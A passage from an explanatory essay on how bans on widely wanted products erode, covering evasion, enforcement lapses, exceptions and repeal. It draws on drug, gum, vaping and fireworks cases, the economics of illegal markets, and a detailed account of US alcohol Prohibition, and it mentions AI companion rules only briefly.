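# Why bans on strongly desired technologies erode and what that means for AI rules

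## What a ban is and how one erodes

A ban is a rule that forbids making, selling or using a product or service, for everyone or for a named group. Governments have banned alcohol, betting, lead-based paint, horse meat, elephant ivory and paid surrogacy, in which a woman carries a pregnancy for someone else for pay. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, notes that drug laws aim to protect the consumer, while bans on wildlife and timber trafficking aim to prevent harm done in production. A Brazilian rosewood chair doesn't endanger the person who sits on it, for example, but illegal logging damages the forest. Many food bans simply follow a culture's morals.

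Some bans last for generations, but others erode, losing force over time as people get around them, the police stop enforcing them, or legislators add exceptions or repeal them. Restrictions on artificial intelligence could erode in the same ways. Some lawmakers have begun to restrict AI companions, which are systems designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance.

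### What a ban forbids

Bans on the same product can forbid different acts. *Just Say Nudge*, from the Cato Institute, lists manufacture, sale, transport, purchase and possession among the possible targets. A ban on supply covers the first three, while a ban on use makes it an offence to buy, hold or consume the product. National alcohol Prohibition in the United States (1920–1933) was mostly of the first kind, since it outlawed most supply but did not suppress purchase and possession to the same degree.

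Singapore's well-known ban on chewing gum covers only production, import and sale, as Caulkins points out. The *Sale of Food (Prohibition of Chewing Gum) Regulations* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2003) prohibit selling gum or advertising it for sale, with a fine of up to S$2,000. The *Regulation of Imports and Exports (Chewing Gum) Regulations* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1995) prohibit bringing it into the country, and a first conviction can bring a fine of S$100,000, two years in prison or both. Neither text makes chewing an offence, but the import rules have no exception for personal use, so someone who chews gum lawfully may still have broken the law by carrying it across the border.

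Singapore treats e-cigarettes differently. The Star's *Singapore bans purchase, use and possession of imitation tobacco products like e-cigarettes* (2018) reports that buying, using or possessing them also became an offence on 1 February 2018. The maximum fine for users rose from S$2,000 to S$10,000 on 1 May 2026, under the law described in gov.sg's *What is the Tobacco and Vaporisers Control Act?* (2026). The police therefore have a reason to stop someone for vaping but not for chewing gum, which will affect any count of offenders.

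Some bans forbid only payment and leave the product and its use legal. *In the Shadow* (Beckert and Wehinger, 2011), a study of illegal markets, treats these as a separate category, with human organs as the main example. Caulkins calls such cases taboo trades. The US National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids anyone to acquire or transfer an organ for transplantation "for valuable consideration", but giving a kidney away is legal and admired. The Netherlands and Portugal likewise permit surrogacy only when the surrogate is unpaid, whereas France, Germany and Italy ban it outright.

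A ban can also apply to one group, most often minors. In *The Social Transformation of Vice*, Skolnick (1988) argued that even a society that decriminalised marijuana use would almost certainly keep banning its sale to minors, because people who disagree about vice in general agree about protecting children. Even with broad agreement, such a rule can be hard to apply, because the product is still legal to sell to everyone else and sellers have to work out which customers are minors.

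Finally, many safety rules ban one version of a product. The United States forbids the sale of walk-behind rotary lawn mowers that lack a "dead man's switch", and no criminal trade in mowers without one has undermined the rule. Mowers with the switch give buyers a substitute, meaning a lawful product that meets much of the same want.

### Illegal and gray markets, decriminalisation and legalisation

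Where people still want a banned thing, someone may offer to sell it. Caulkins defines an illegal market as transactions between willing buyers and sellers, at least one of whom the law can punish for taking part. The word "willing" excludes fraud and coercion. An illegal market need not involve gangs or violence. The trade in counterfeit goods is among the largest illegal markets by value, but it produces few of the street shootings or turf wars that people associate with drugs.

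A gray market is trade in a product that is lawful in some channel or for some purpose, but is sold outside that channel or purpose. Gray and black markets overlap. In the United States, a patient with a prescription may lawfully buy the painkiller hydromorphone from a licensed pharmacy. If the patient resells the pills to a friend, the sale is illegal, even though the pills came from a regulated factory and pharmacy. Other gray trade breaks no criminal law. For example, a dealer may buy cameras cheaply in one country and resell them in another without the maker's approval. Both kinds of trade have a lawful supply close at hand, which an outright ban on the product would remove.

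*What is decriminalisation of drugs*, from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), acknowledges that there is no universal agreement on the terms for relaxing a ban. Decriminalisation commonly means reducing or removing penalties, usually for users, while supply stays forbidden. Legalisation means making supply lawful, usually under regulation. *Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy* (Donohue, Ewing and Peloquin) gives US policy on alcohol and tobacco as the model of legalisation, since possession and sale are lawful and the state regulates and taxes them. Hughes (2023), an EUDA official, adds depenalisation, for cases where the authorities no longer apply a penalty that the law provides.

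Caulkins rejects the idea that decriminalisation is legalisation half done. In many places most drug arrests are for possession, so dropping those penalties could cut arrests by more than half. But supply would remain in criminal hands, and if more people bought drugs because the risk had gone, dealers would earn more than before. Decriminalisation can also apply to sellers instead of buyers. Sweden's 1999 law on prostitution, the first version of what is now called the Nordic model, removed penalties for sellers and kept or raised them for buyers.

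### Four forms of erosion

Erosion takes four forms, and a single ban can suffer several of them at once.

Evasion means getting something despite a ban on it, inside or outside the jurisdiction. For example, couples who live where surrogacy is illegal travel to a place where it is legal and pay for it there.

Enforcement lapses when the authorities stop applying a rule that is still on the books. As of 2024, the US federal government still prohibited cannabis but chose not to act against companies that complied with their state's laws.

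An exception is a legal route to the banned thing, either added to the rule or found in it. Caulkins reports that the number of US states with some legal access to raw milk rose from 32 in 2004 to 43 in 2017. Some states allowed sales only at the farm. Others allowed "herd shares", in which customers buy part of a herd and receive its milk without technically buying milk.

Formal repeal removes the ban from the law, as Michigan did for surrogacy in 2024.

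Singapore's gum rule shows how an exception can widen. In trade talks with the United States, Singapore agreed to admit gum with therapeutic value, and its chief negotiator told the press that doctors and dentists would prescribe it. Wrigley, the gum maker, then asked to sell some of its products over the counter. The government agreed, on condition that pharmacists record each buyer's particulars. The Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Importation and Sale of Chewing Gum with Therapeutic Value* (2003) explained the change and added that the provision was "not intended to overturn the ban". The ban on ordinary gum did remain, but the exception had widened from prescriptions to over-the-counter sales before the first pack was sold in 2004. Determining whether such an exception weakens a ban or relieves the pressure on it requires evidence from each case.

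Erosion can also be reversed. Oregon decriminalised drug possession in 2021 and later made it a crime again, and Thailand has been undoing its decriminalisation of recreational cannabis.

### Who relaxes a ban, and what replaces it

Caulkins identifies at least five ways a ban can erode. Legislatures can change the law. Voters can change it directly, as they did for cannabis in many US states. Courts can strike it down, as Canada's Supreme Court did with the country's prostitution laws. The other two ways leave the law unchanged. The authorities may lack the capacity to enforce it, as is roughly the case with street vendors of fake Rolex watches, or they may have the capacity but no longer care to use it, as in places that tolerate prostitution.

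Repeal and exceptions come from legislatures, voters and courts, and enforcement lapses when the authorities fail to act. Evasion needs no official decision. It can start on the day a ban takes effect, and if it grows large enough, it may be why the authorities can no longer enforce the ban.

What follows a ban matters as much as who ended it. Caulkins draws on a 1978 article by the sociologists Jerome Skolnick and John Dombrink, who used the term "nullification" for cases where a law disappears and no regulation replaces it. A court ruling can have this effect, because judges can void a statute without writing a new one. Most legalisations, however, replace the ban with regulation. The newly legal trade may come under the general rules for similar businesses, rules written specially for it, such as a cannabis tax, or a licensing system. Parts of the old ban often survive under the new rules.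 Quebec, where cannabis is legal, still forbids cannabis vapes, products above 30% potency and edibles likely to appeal to the young.

### How to measure erosion

Researchers can look at how many people use the banned thing, what it costs, how many people the police catch, what the public thinks of the rule, and the text of the law. Each measure gives some information, but they often conflict.

A ban's effect on use is the gap between actual use and what use would be if the product were sold freely. A count of users under the ban measures only how common evasion is. Suppose that 40% of adults would use a product if it were sold freely and that 15% use it under a ban. The ban has cut use by more than half, even though in a large country millions of people are still breaking the rule or getting round it. Nobody can observe the 40%, so researchers have to infer it from use before the ban, after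 it, or in a neighbouring place without one.

American Prohibition shows that impressions of a ban can differ widely from its outcomes. Skolnick cites a federal commission that found drinking had become more popular in some social groups as illegal bars became a mark of status. He also cites evidence that liver disease declined in the same period, which suggests there were fewer very heavy drinkers. Both could be true, and Caulkins concludes that Prohibition probably reduced drinking notably.

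Price offers indirect evidence of a ban's effect, since a ban that makes supply risky should make the product more expensive. Caulkins notes that legalisation greatly reduced the price of cannabis per milligram of THC, its main intoxicant, so the earlier ban had evidently kept that price up. Price per gram is a less reliable measure because potency varies. *Cannabis laws in Europe* (2023), published by the EU drugs agency under its former name, EMCDDA, reports that cannabis resin sold in Europe averaged 21% THC in 2020 and herbal cannabis 11%. At the same price per gram, a buyer could therefore get almost twice as much THC from resin.

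Arrest figures are the easiest evidence to find but the hardest to interpret. Skolnick reports that US arrests for gambling fell by 67.7% between 1960 and 1974, even as crime rose sharply. Americans were still betting, but the police had largely lost interest in it. A high count is equally ambiguous. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Tobacco (Control of Advertisements and Sale) (Amendment) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) gives 5,170 people caught possessing or using vaporisers in the six months to the end of February 2026, after a new enforcement drive began. That number could reflect widespread vaping, diligent policing or both. Even numerous arrests may involve only a small share of users. EMCDDA estimated that 22.2 million adults in the EU had used cannabis in the past year, compared with some 642,000 recorded offences of use or possession in 2020, or about one for every 35 users.

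Estimates of an illegal market's size deserve still more caution, because sellers do not publish accounts. Skolnick cites a figure of $31.65 billion for all illegal wagers in the United States in 1985. Beckert and Wehinger cite a 2003 source that puts illegal sports betting alone at $380 billion. Growth may explain part of the difference, but Beckert and Wehinger warn that such estimates vary widely, which shows how imprecise they are.

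People can also support a rule while breaking it. The humorist Will Rogers remarked of the Prohibition years that Americans voted dry and drank wet, and Skolnick reports that most Americans who commit adultery say they disapprove of it. Support for a rule can outlast obedience to it, sometimes by decades. Once support fades, the law may change quickly. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007), an economist's study of trades that people find distasteful, found that repugnance can persist for a very long time, but that the institutions built on it can change relatively fast once it shifts.

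The text of the law is the least ambiguous measure of a ban's strength, but it can also be the most misleading. When Skolnick wrote, most US states still prohibited adultery but almost never enforced the prohibition. Dutch authorities have tolerated cannabis sales in "coffeeshops" since the 1970s, but outside a recent pilot scheme the shops must buy their stock from illegal suppliers. A stricter text doesn't prove that a ban is stronger, either. Singapore raised its penalties for vaping in 2026 because the government judged the existing law too weak for the problem.

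Caulkins lists "prohibitions almost always fail" among the myths of the subject, and argues that successful bans are easy to overlook because they leave no troublesome illegal market behind. American limits on consumer fireworks, for example, appear to have reduced eye injuries without producing a black market remotely like the one in cannabis. Anyone who studies only alcohol and drugs will miss such cases. A ban on lawn mowers without safety switches proves little, since few people want one. The useful comparison is between bans that held and bans that eroded, among things that many people want. A ban has held if the authorities still enforce it, its exceptions remain narrow, and use stays well below what it would be if sales were unrestricted.

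## The argument that strong demand defeats a ban

Many critics of prohibition hold that no government can ban something for long if enough people want it. Spelled out, their argument has five premises:

1. The want survives the ban.
2. The want draws sellers who are willing to break the law.
3. The authorities cannot remove those sellers at a bearable cost.
4. Visible evasion and the side effects of enforcement lower public support for the ban.
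5. Lawmakers then relax or repeal it.

The argument works only if every one of these premises holds. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, a ban would end in repeal only about a third of the time.

Each step in the argument can fail. Demand may fall because fewer young people pick up the habit or because buyers settle for a substitute. Paying blood donors is legal in the United States, but since 1978 blood from paid donors has had to be labeled as such. Caulkins reports that there is essentially no demand for blood with that label, so the trade disappeared.

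Sellers may never appear if customers are too few or too scattered to justify the risk, or if the authorities act before a trade exists. In 1984 Congress let the Drug Enforcement Administration ban a new drug in an emergency without the usual consultation, so that it could act that early. Enforcement may also cost little if the sellers are a handful of large firms with premises, bank accounts and other products to sell, because they are much easier to police than thousands of street dealers.

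Public support for a ban may hold up, or even grow, if people blame the damage on the sellers and not on the ban. In May 2023, more than 100,000 people a year were dying of drug overdoses in the United States. That month the House of Representatives passed the HALT Fentanyl Act, a bill to increase criminal penalties, by 289 votes to 133, according to Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023).

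Finally, lawmakers may simply leave an unenforced ban on the books, as they did for decades with American gambling laws.

### How a ban raises the price

A ban on supply acts partly like a tax because it makes selling more expensive. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) divides the extra cost into three parts: the expense of hiding the work, the loss of some goods to seizure and the risk of punishment.

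Suppose a product costs $1 to make legally and secrecy adds 50 cents. The authorities seize one unit in five, and the punishment for each seized unit is as bad for the seller as losing $4.50. The seller has to make five units to deliver four. Making five costs $7.50, and the punishment for the seized unit brings the total to $12. Each delivered unit must therefore sell for $3, or three times the legal price.

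How far use then falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. Demand is inelastic if the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic if it is below −1. This definition applies only to small changes. Multiplying a 200% price rise by an elasticity of −0.5, for example, would wrongly suggest that nobody buys the product. If the elasticity stays at a constant value E as the price triples, the quantity is multiplied by 3^E and total spending by 3^(1+E). The table starts from 100 units sold at $1 each.

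| Price elasticity | Units bought at $3 | Change in use | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 58 | −42% | $173 | +73% |
| −1 | 33 | −67% | $100 | none |
| −1.5 | 19 | −81% | $58 | −42% |

When buyers respond weakly to price, a ban reduces use less and illegal sellers earn more. But even at a price elasticity of −0.5, a ban cuts use by more than 40%.

In the model, competition keeps sellers' average profit at zero even when revenue rises, because the extra money goes on secrecy, replacement goods and compensation for risk. Sellers who escape capture make large profits, however, and Becker and colleagues argue that those profits give them the means to corrupt officials.

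Nobody knows the true price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs, because data on prices and quantities are scarce. Becker and colleagues put the central estimate at about −0.5, but results vary widely between studies.

The comparison with a tax has two limits. First, a ban can also burden buyers directly, through time spent searching, worry and the risk of arrest. Suppose these triple the total burden of buying, which includes the price, while the price itself stays at $1. At an elasticity of −0.5, use falls by the same 42%, but spending also falls by 42%. A ban that makes a product harder to get, but no more expensive, therefore gives illegal sellers no extra income.

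Second, illegal suppliers can find cheaper methods. Midgette and Reuter (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets*, describe fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a cheaper and more potent replacement for heroin. Street sales of both drugs were illegal, but the switch lowered the price that enforcement was supposed to keep high.

### When enforcement costs more than it saves

Becker and colleagues also ask when enforcing a ban is worth the cost. Their answer depends on what happens when enforcement removes one more unit of a $1 product from the market.

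When enforcement removes one unit from the market, the buyer loses something worth about $1. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, total spending also rises by about $1, and in a competitive market that money pays for resources used to supply the product illegally. Society is therefore $2 worse off, before counting any harm the unit would have done. Enforcement is worthwhile only if that harm exceeds $2, or twice the unit's value to the user. If the elasticity is −1.5, removing the unit saves about 33 cents of resources, so the harm needs to exceed only 67 cents.

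With a tax on a legal product, by contrast, removing one unit saves the full $1 it cost to make, and the tax on the remaining units goes to the government instead of being spent on secrecy. If the tax costs nothing to collect, any harm justifies some reduction in use.

Therefore, when demand is inelastic and an extra unit still has some positive value to society, the best amount of enforcement is none, even if catching sellers costs the government nothing. Adding the cost of police and prisons strengthens the result, because a market that shrinks slowly leaves more sellers to catch. If demand is elastic enough, tougher enforcement can reduce the government's costs, because it leaves less illegal trade to police.

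The result assumes that sellers compete and have constant unit costs, although the paper extends the analysis to sellers whose costs differ. It also assumes that the government aims to maximise social welfare and that punishment works by imposing real costs on suppliers. The model starts from what users are willing to pay and subtracts harm. Someone who thinks that addicted or very young buyers misjudge their own interests would subtract much more, and might support enforcement based on the same figures.

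Becker and colleagues also argue that a tax could reduce use by more than the best-designed ban. If illegal sellers need $3 to cover their costs, the government can tax the legal product until it sells for slightly less than $3, and illegal sellers will lose their customers. The government must still be ready to punish untaxed sales, but few people will attempt them. The argument assumes that legalisation does not itself increase demand, and they concede that the evidence on that is unclear. It also assumes that legislators will set the tax high enough. Caulkins finds that the forms of legalisation that win politically in the United States have lower taxes and fewer rules than public health experts would choose.

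The paper therefore supports the premise about the cost of enforcement well, but gives little support to the premise about lawmakers. Its calculation is about whether a ban is worth enforcing, but governments can keep a costly ban for a very long time. Becker and colleagues pointed out that every US president since Richard Nixon had fought a "war" on drugs and none had claimed victory.

### Kelly's claim that bans only delay a technology

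Kevin Kelly, who helped launch the magazine *Wired*, makes a broader claim in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). Collins (2012), in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, summarises Kelly as arguing that bans on technologies neither work nor last, and are usually gone by the next technological cycle. Fake (2011), in *Technology is both constructive and destructive*, reports Kelly's view that bans in effect postpone technologies, and mentions the Japanese shogun who banned guns from samurai combat.

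Kelly offers two main kinds of evidence. The first is simultaneous invention. Several people independently developed the light bulb and calculus, and farming began separately on different continents, so stopping one inventor may achieve little. The second is that technologies rarely die out. According to *Technophilia's Big Tent* in Issues in Science and Technology, Kelly looked up every farm tool on two pages of an 1894–95 mail-order catalogue and found them all still on sale in some form.

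At least one historical case fits the claim well. England banned the export of its industrial machinery, but smugglers regularly took out machines, blueprints and skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. By then the policy looked futile, and Parliament repealed it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of the technology.

The Japanese example supports Kelly's argument much less. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts the same firearms ban as a success for restraint because it lasted 250 years. If a delay of 250 years is a failure, no ban could succeed, since any ban might end one day. A claim about delay is testable only if it includes the length of the delay. Delay may also be valuable in itself. One reader of Fake's post cited the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that slowing industrialisation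 gave English society time to adjust.

A product can survive with very few users, so the survival of old farm tools does not show that bans fail. Kelly's advice also leaves room for restrictions. In a talk published as Kelly and Myers (2010), *What Technology Wants*, Kelly said that the insecticide DDT did great damage when farmers sprayed it over cotton fields but could save lives when used around houses against malaria. A rule that forbade spraying DDT on cotton but allowed its use against malaria would be a ban with an exception.

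Maas lists many technologies that governments gave up or never built. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and treaties ended Vietnam-era weather-control programmes. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds civil nuclear power, which Italy banned and US safety rules made about ten times more expensive to build. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power remained uncompetitive and there was less pressure to loosen the restrictions.

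These cases refute the claim that bans on technologies always fail, but they are weak evidence about consumer products, because individuals don't buy reactors on the black market. AI Impacts also acknowledges that much of the benefit of nuclear power is spread across the public, so no single company or person has a strong reason to fight for it. Maas is also cautious about applying these cases to AI, because AI lacks some of the features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long period of development without profitable products.

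Caulkins's reply to the "myth" that bans almost always fail is more relevant, because it concerns things people buy for themselves. All or parts of the United States ban foie gras, haggis, horse meat and fugu (a poisonous fish), and organised crime doesn't make large profits from any of them. Few Americans strongly desire most of these foods, though, so their bans barely test the argument about strong demand.

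Fireworks are a better test, and the results are mixed. The American restrictions appear to have reduced injuries, but Caulkins reports that buyers evaded them and that nearly all the stricter state limits have disappeared in recent decades. A ban can reduce harm for years and still lose political support. It can "fail" by not reducing use or by not lasting, and evidence of one kind of failure isn't evidence of the other.

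Bans can also end without an illegal market to undermine them. Every US state once had a law against sodomy, for example. Most states repealed theirs over several decades, and the Supreme Court struck down the rest in 2003.

### The "Iron Law of Prohibition"

Opponents of bans often cite an "iron law" that Richard Cowan, later the director of a group that campaigns for legal marijuana, proposed in a 1986 essay on crack cocaine: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become." If the law holds, enforcement makes the remaining use more dangerous, which should weaken support for the ban.

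Smuggling costs depend on bulk. Suppose a crate holds either 20 drinks' worth of beer or 200 drinks' worth of whiskey, and each drink costs $1 when legal. If the risk of smuggling adds $100 to every crate, a drink of beer now costs $6 but a drink of whiskey costs only $1.50. This gives even buyers who used to prefer beer a new reason to choose whiskey. A letter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the law as an extension of the Alchian–Allen effect, a 1964 economic principle that a fixed charge per item makes the better or stronger version relatively cheaper.

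American drinkers shifted from beer towards spirits during Prohibition. In 2017 the public health researchers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis argued that opioid use had shifted in the same way, from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl. Fentanyl is so compact that, by an estimate Undark cites, all the illicit fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would have fitted into ten industrial barrels.

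Caulkins accepts the logic but says that bulk is only one influence on potency, and often not the most important. Cannabis is his clearest counterexample. The THC content of marijuana seized in the United States never exceeded 5% before 2000. Soon after legalisation, cannabis flower in licensed shops routinely exceeded 20% THC, and some extracts now reach 90%. Keith Humphreys, a psychiatry professor, adds that legal wine has also become stronger, and attributes such changes to profit.

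The need to reduce bulk doesn't fully explain the fentanyl trade. Much of the drug enters the country in pills that weigh 100 to 120 milligrams but contain only about 2 milligrams of fentanyl. If traffickers cared above all about bulk, Caulkins argues, they would smuggle pure powder and press the pills after crossing the border. Fentanyl also appeals to suppliers because it is cheap to make and doesn't depend on poppy crops, which can fail.

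The counterexamples show that the iron law does not always hold, and Beletsky has said that it is not "ironclad". They do not rule out a tendency towards stronger products where bulk is a large part of what makes a ban hard to evade, as it was for alcohol. Peter Reuter, a drug policy researcher, dislikes the name "iron law" but thinks it describes a real pattern.

Enforcement can also make drug use more dangerous without changing the drugs' potency. A study of Marion County, Indiana, found that fatal overdoses rose near the site of an opioid seizure and stayed high for three weeks. The researchers suggest that people who had lost a familiar dealer bought drugs whose strength they could not judge. The study shows only an association, but the explanation is plausible and does not depend on the Iron Law.

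### Three meanings of "strongly desired"

A product can be strongly desired in three senses, and each supports a different part of the argument.

A banned technology may have many users. Large numbers of users strain the police and the courts, make evasion visible and give politicians a reason to worry about votes. But each user may care only a little about the technology. The number of people who use an AI companion, for example, does not measure how much they would pay or how much trouble they would put up with to keep it.

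A product may instead have users who are intensely attached to it or badly need it, even if they are few or buy it only once. Caulkins cites an estimate of 50 to 350 abortions for every 1,000 live births in the United States in the 1960s, before the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide. Many women took serious legal and medical risks to get one, though it was not a habitual purchase. Demand this strong is likely to survive a ban, and may lead people to travel abroad or campaign to change the law.

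Finally, strong demand can mean that buyers are insensitive to price. This is the sense that matters in the economic model, because it determines how much money a ban sends to illegal sellers. Buyers can be insensitive to price without being very attached to a product. Few people love salt, but most would buy nearly as much if its price doubled, because it costs so little. Someone devoted to an expensive product, however, may have to give it up when the price triples.

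Price sensitivity can also change with time. Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, developed in the 1980s, implies that users of addictive goods respond more to a lasting price rise over several years than they do at first. A ban that seems to have little effect in its first year may therefore reduce use considerably later, if the authorities can keep the price high.

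## Alcohol prohibition and the cost of enforcement

Under national Prohibition in the United States, drinking followed the opposite course from the one Becker and Murphy's theory predicts when an addictive product becomes permanently more expensive. It fell most in the first few years, then began to rise again because enforcement changed, although the ban remained in the Constitution. Local voters had a large say in how strictly the police applied the ban, and many came to think that strict enforcement cost too much.

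### What the law banned and who enforced it

The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919. From January 1920 it prohibited the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" but did not define the term. In the National Prohibition Act of 1919, better known as the Volstead Act, Congress defined it as any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol, so the ban applied to beer and wine as well as spirits.

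The Act left several legal ways to obtain and drink alcohol. Drinking was not an offence, and people could keep and serve at home whatever they had bought before the ban. Households could make cider and fruit juice, some of which fermented, for their own use. Doctors could prescribe liquor, and clergy could obtain wine for religious services.

García-Jimeno (2011), in an early draft of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, reports that almost 80% of US counties already had some form of prohibition just before the Eighteenth Amendment, up from 15% at most in 1900. The Anti-Saloon League and its allies had won local bans first, then state bans. They avoided aligning with either party, and their votes could decide close elections.

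Federal, state and local authorities shared responsibility for enforcement. Congress expected most people to comply and local police to deal with the rest, so it created only a small federal force. In practice the ban depended on sheriffs, judges and juries who answered to their neighbours. A judge in Oklahoma, which was dry before the national ban, said no candidate for sheriff could win if voters knew he meant to enforce the liquor law.

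Federal prosecutions for Prohibition offences rose from just over 100 per million people in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80% of federal criminal cases. The courts coped by holding "bargain days", on which defendants pleaded guilty in return for a small fine.

Some states then stopped helping to enforce the ban. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, Montana in 1925, and Nevada and Wisconsin in 1928. Alcohol remained illegal in all four states, but only federal agents still had to enforce the ban there.

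### How much Americans drank

The federal government has reliable figures for alcohol consumption before and after Prohibition but none for the years between, so researchers have to infer how much people drank from signs such as deaths from cirrhosis, admissions to mental hospitals and arrests for drunkenness.

Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests can both mislead as measures of drinking. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after heavy drinkers cut down, because the liver can partly recover, but a rise in drinking may take years or decades to cause deaths. Cirrhosis figures are therefore a better guide to an early fall in drinking than to a later rise. Drunkenness arrests respond faster, but they also depend on how many drunk people the police choose to arrest.

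The economist Clark Warburton published the first careful estimates in *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932), combining several methods. *Policy Decentralization in the Post-Prohibition Era* (Arnold and Sieg, 2023) compares his figures with the official ones. The table converts the percentages into gallons of pure alcohol a year for each person aged 15 or over.

| Period | Gallons per person | Share of 1911–14 level | Basis |
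|---|---|---|---|
| 1911–14 | 2.39 | 100% | Official statistics |
| Early 1920s | 0.6–0.7 | 25–30% | Warburton |
| 1930 | 1.4–1.7 | 60–70% | Warburton |
| 1935–55 | 1.8–1.9 | 75–80% | Official statistics |

Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, repeated Warburton's estimate of consumption using statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They had data from after repeal, which Warburton lacked, so they could check these statistics against known consumption both before and after Prohibition. Their results were almost the same as Warburton's, with consumption falling to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level and then recovering to 60–70%.

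The national ban caused only part of the early fall in drinking. Congress quadrupled the beer tax between 1917 and 1919 and raised the tax on spirits from $1.10 to $6.40 a gallon. Many states had also passed their own bans. In García-Jimeno's data for 255 cities, drunkenness arrests dropped from about 18 to 7 per 1,000 people before national Prohibition began and started to rise again in 1920.

Estimates of how much Prohibition reduced drinking in its later years depend on the comparison used. Drinking in 1930 was 30–40% below its level in 1911–14. But Miron and Zwiebel found that Americans drank almost the same amount just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition, which suggests that by then the ban was preventing very little drinking. Other factors complicate both comparisons. The years after repeal fell during the Depression, when people had less money to spend on alcohol, and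 some states and counties still banned it.

*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron offers three possible explanations: drinkers may have been insensitive to price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden, or prices may not have risen much because illegal suppliers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. He finds some support for the third.

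Price quotations from the period conflict with that explanation. They show that prices rose by more than 700% for beer and 270% for spirits. The economist Irving Fisher collected the quotations to show that Prohibition was working, and a Cato Institute paper cites them in support of the Iron Law. But an illegal market has no published price list, so a few quotations may not represent what most drinkers paid.

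The evidence that prohibition improved health is also weaker than the early fall in drinking would suggest. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans had little effect on cirrhosis deaths. Those deaths fall quickly when heavy drinkers cut down, so the result suggests that the heaviest drinkers did not cut down much under state bans. Drunkenness arrests may have fallen more than cirrhosis deaths because the bans closed saloons, where much of the public drunkenness had occurred, while heavy drinkers found alcohol elsewhere.

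### What cities learned from enforcing the ban

*The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2016) tries to explain how Prohibition, a policy popular enough to enter the Constitution, lost its support within 14 years. It argues that beliefs about the cost of enforcement changed much faster than moral views about alcohol.

Each voter in his model has a moral view, meaning how much other people's drinking bothers them, and a belief about how much crime enforcement will cause. The voters of each city decide by majority how much to spend on police. More policing reduces drinking and ordinary crime, but it takes money from other services and can provoke violence in the illegal market. The model represents that violence with a simple equation:

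Crime due to Prohibition = θ × (alcohol sold with no enforcement − alcohol sold with enforcement)

Here θ (theta) is the extra crime for each unit of alcohol that enforcement removes from the market. Nobody knows its value when the ban begins, and most voters are optimistic that it is low. Each year voters see their city's homicide rate and revise their estimate of θ using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. They then choose the next year's level of enforcement.

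Suppose a city's police remove 40 units of alcohol from the market and voters expect no extra killings. If the city then has two more killings than usual, that suggests a θ of 0.05 extra killings per unit removed. Voters will raise their estimate only part of the way to 0.05, because homicides also vary by chance. Voters in a city that barely enforces the ban can learn very little from its homicide rate about what strict enforcement would do.

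García-Jimeno estimated the model with annual figures for homicides, drunkenness arrests and police spending in 66 cities. He inferred moral views largely from religion, because Baptists and Methodists tended to support Prohibition, while Catholics, Lutherans and Jews were more tolerant of alcohol. He attributes a 15% increase in the homicide rate to enforcement of the ban. As voters learned about this effect, cities adjusted their enforcement, and the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its earlier size.

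To separate the effect of enforcement from other changes in those years, he relies partly on the fact that states went dry at different dates, so in any given year some cities had spent longer under Prohibition than others. He uses arrests to help estimate the size of the alcohol market, and police spending to measure how hard a city was trying to control it. He assumes that enforcement causes this extra crime only under Prohibition, and that the ban changed neither people's taste for alcohol nor how police treated drunks.

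García-Jimeno's *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Moral Conflict"* (2016) tests whether changes in taste drove the fall in drunkenness arrests. In cities that already had a ban, arrests fell further when neighbouring states also went dry. The law in those cities had not changed, so the most likely cause is that smugglers had lost a nearby source of supply. This counts against the taste explanation. The effect appears in a sample of more than 230 cities but not in the 66 he used for the main model.

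The 15% figure depends heavily on the model. In a simpler comparison of the same 66 cities, the homicide rate in the ninth year of Prohibition was 2.3 per 100,000 higher than before the ban, but the standard error was 2.6, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Repeal provides stronger evidence of a link. It was associated with a fall of about 4.6 homicides per 100,000 in a city with average attitudes to alcohol, but only 0.2 in the driest city. This pattern is consistent with the illegal trade causing killings, because repeal would have ended a larger trade in cities with more drinkers.

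Enforcement also took public money and put officers in danger. By the tenth year under Prohibition, the police share of a city's budget was about 1.2 percentage points higher than before. The number of officers killed or injured while enforcing the ban rose from 54 in 1923–24 to 227 in 1929–30, then fell to 14 in 1931–32, when officers were carrying out few dangerous operations.

Cities that disliked Prohibition could not avoid these costs by ignoring alcohol, because the illegal trade led to murders and the police who raided bars also investigated them. García-Jimeno argues that this is why police spending fell more slowly in the cities most tolerant of drinking, even though their voters least wanted the ban enforced.

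Dry laws may have worked better in places that chose them. *Closing Time* (Howard and Ornaghi 2021) compared counties in the same state that went dry earlier or later, and found that early adoption increased population and farmland values. The study covers local bans, often in farming areas, whereas García-Jimeno's covers large cities, many of which had a ban imposed on them. The two results are compatible if bans work less well where more local people want to break them.

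### Why repeal came in 1933

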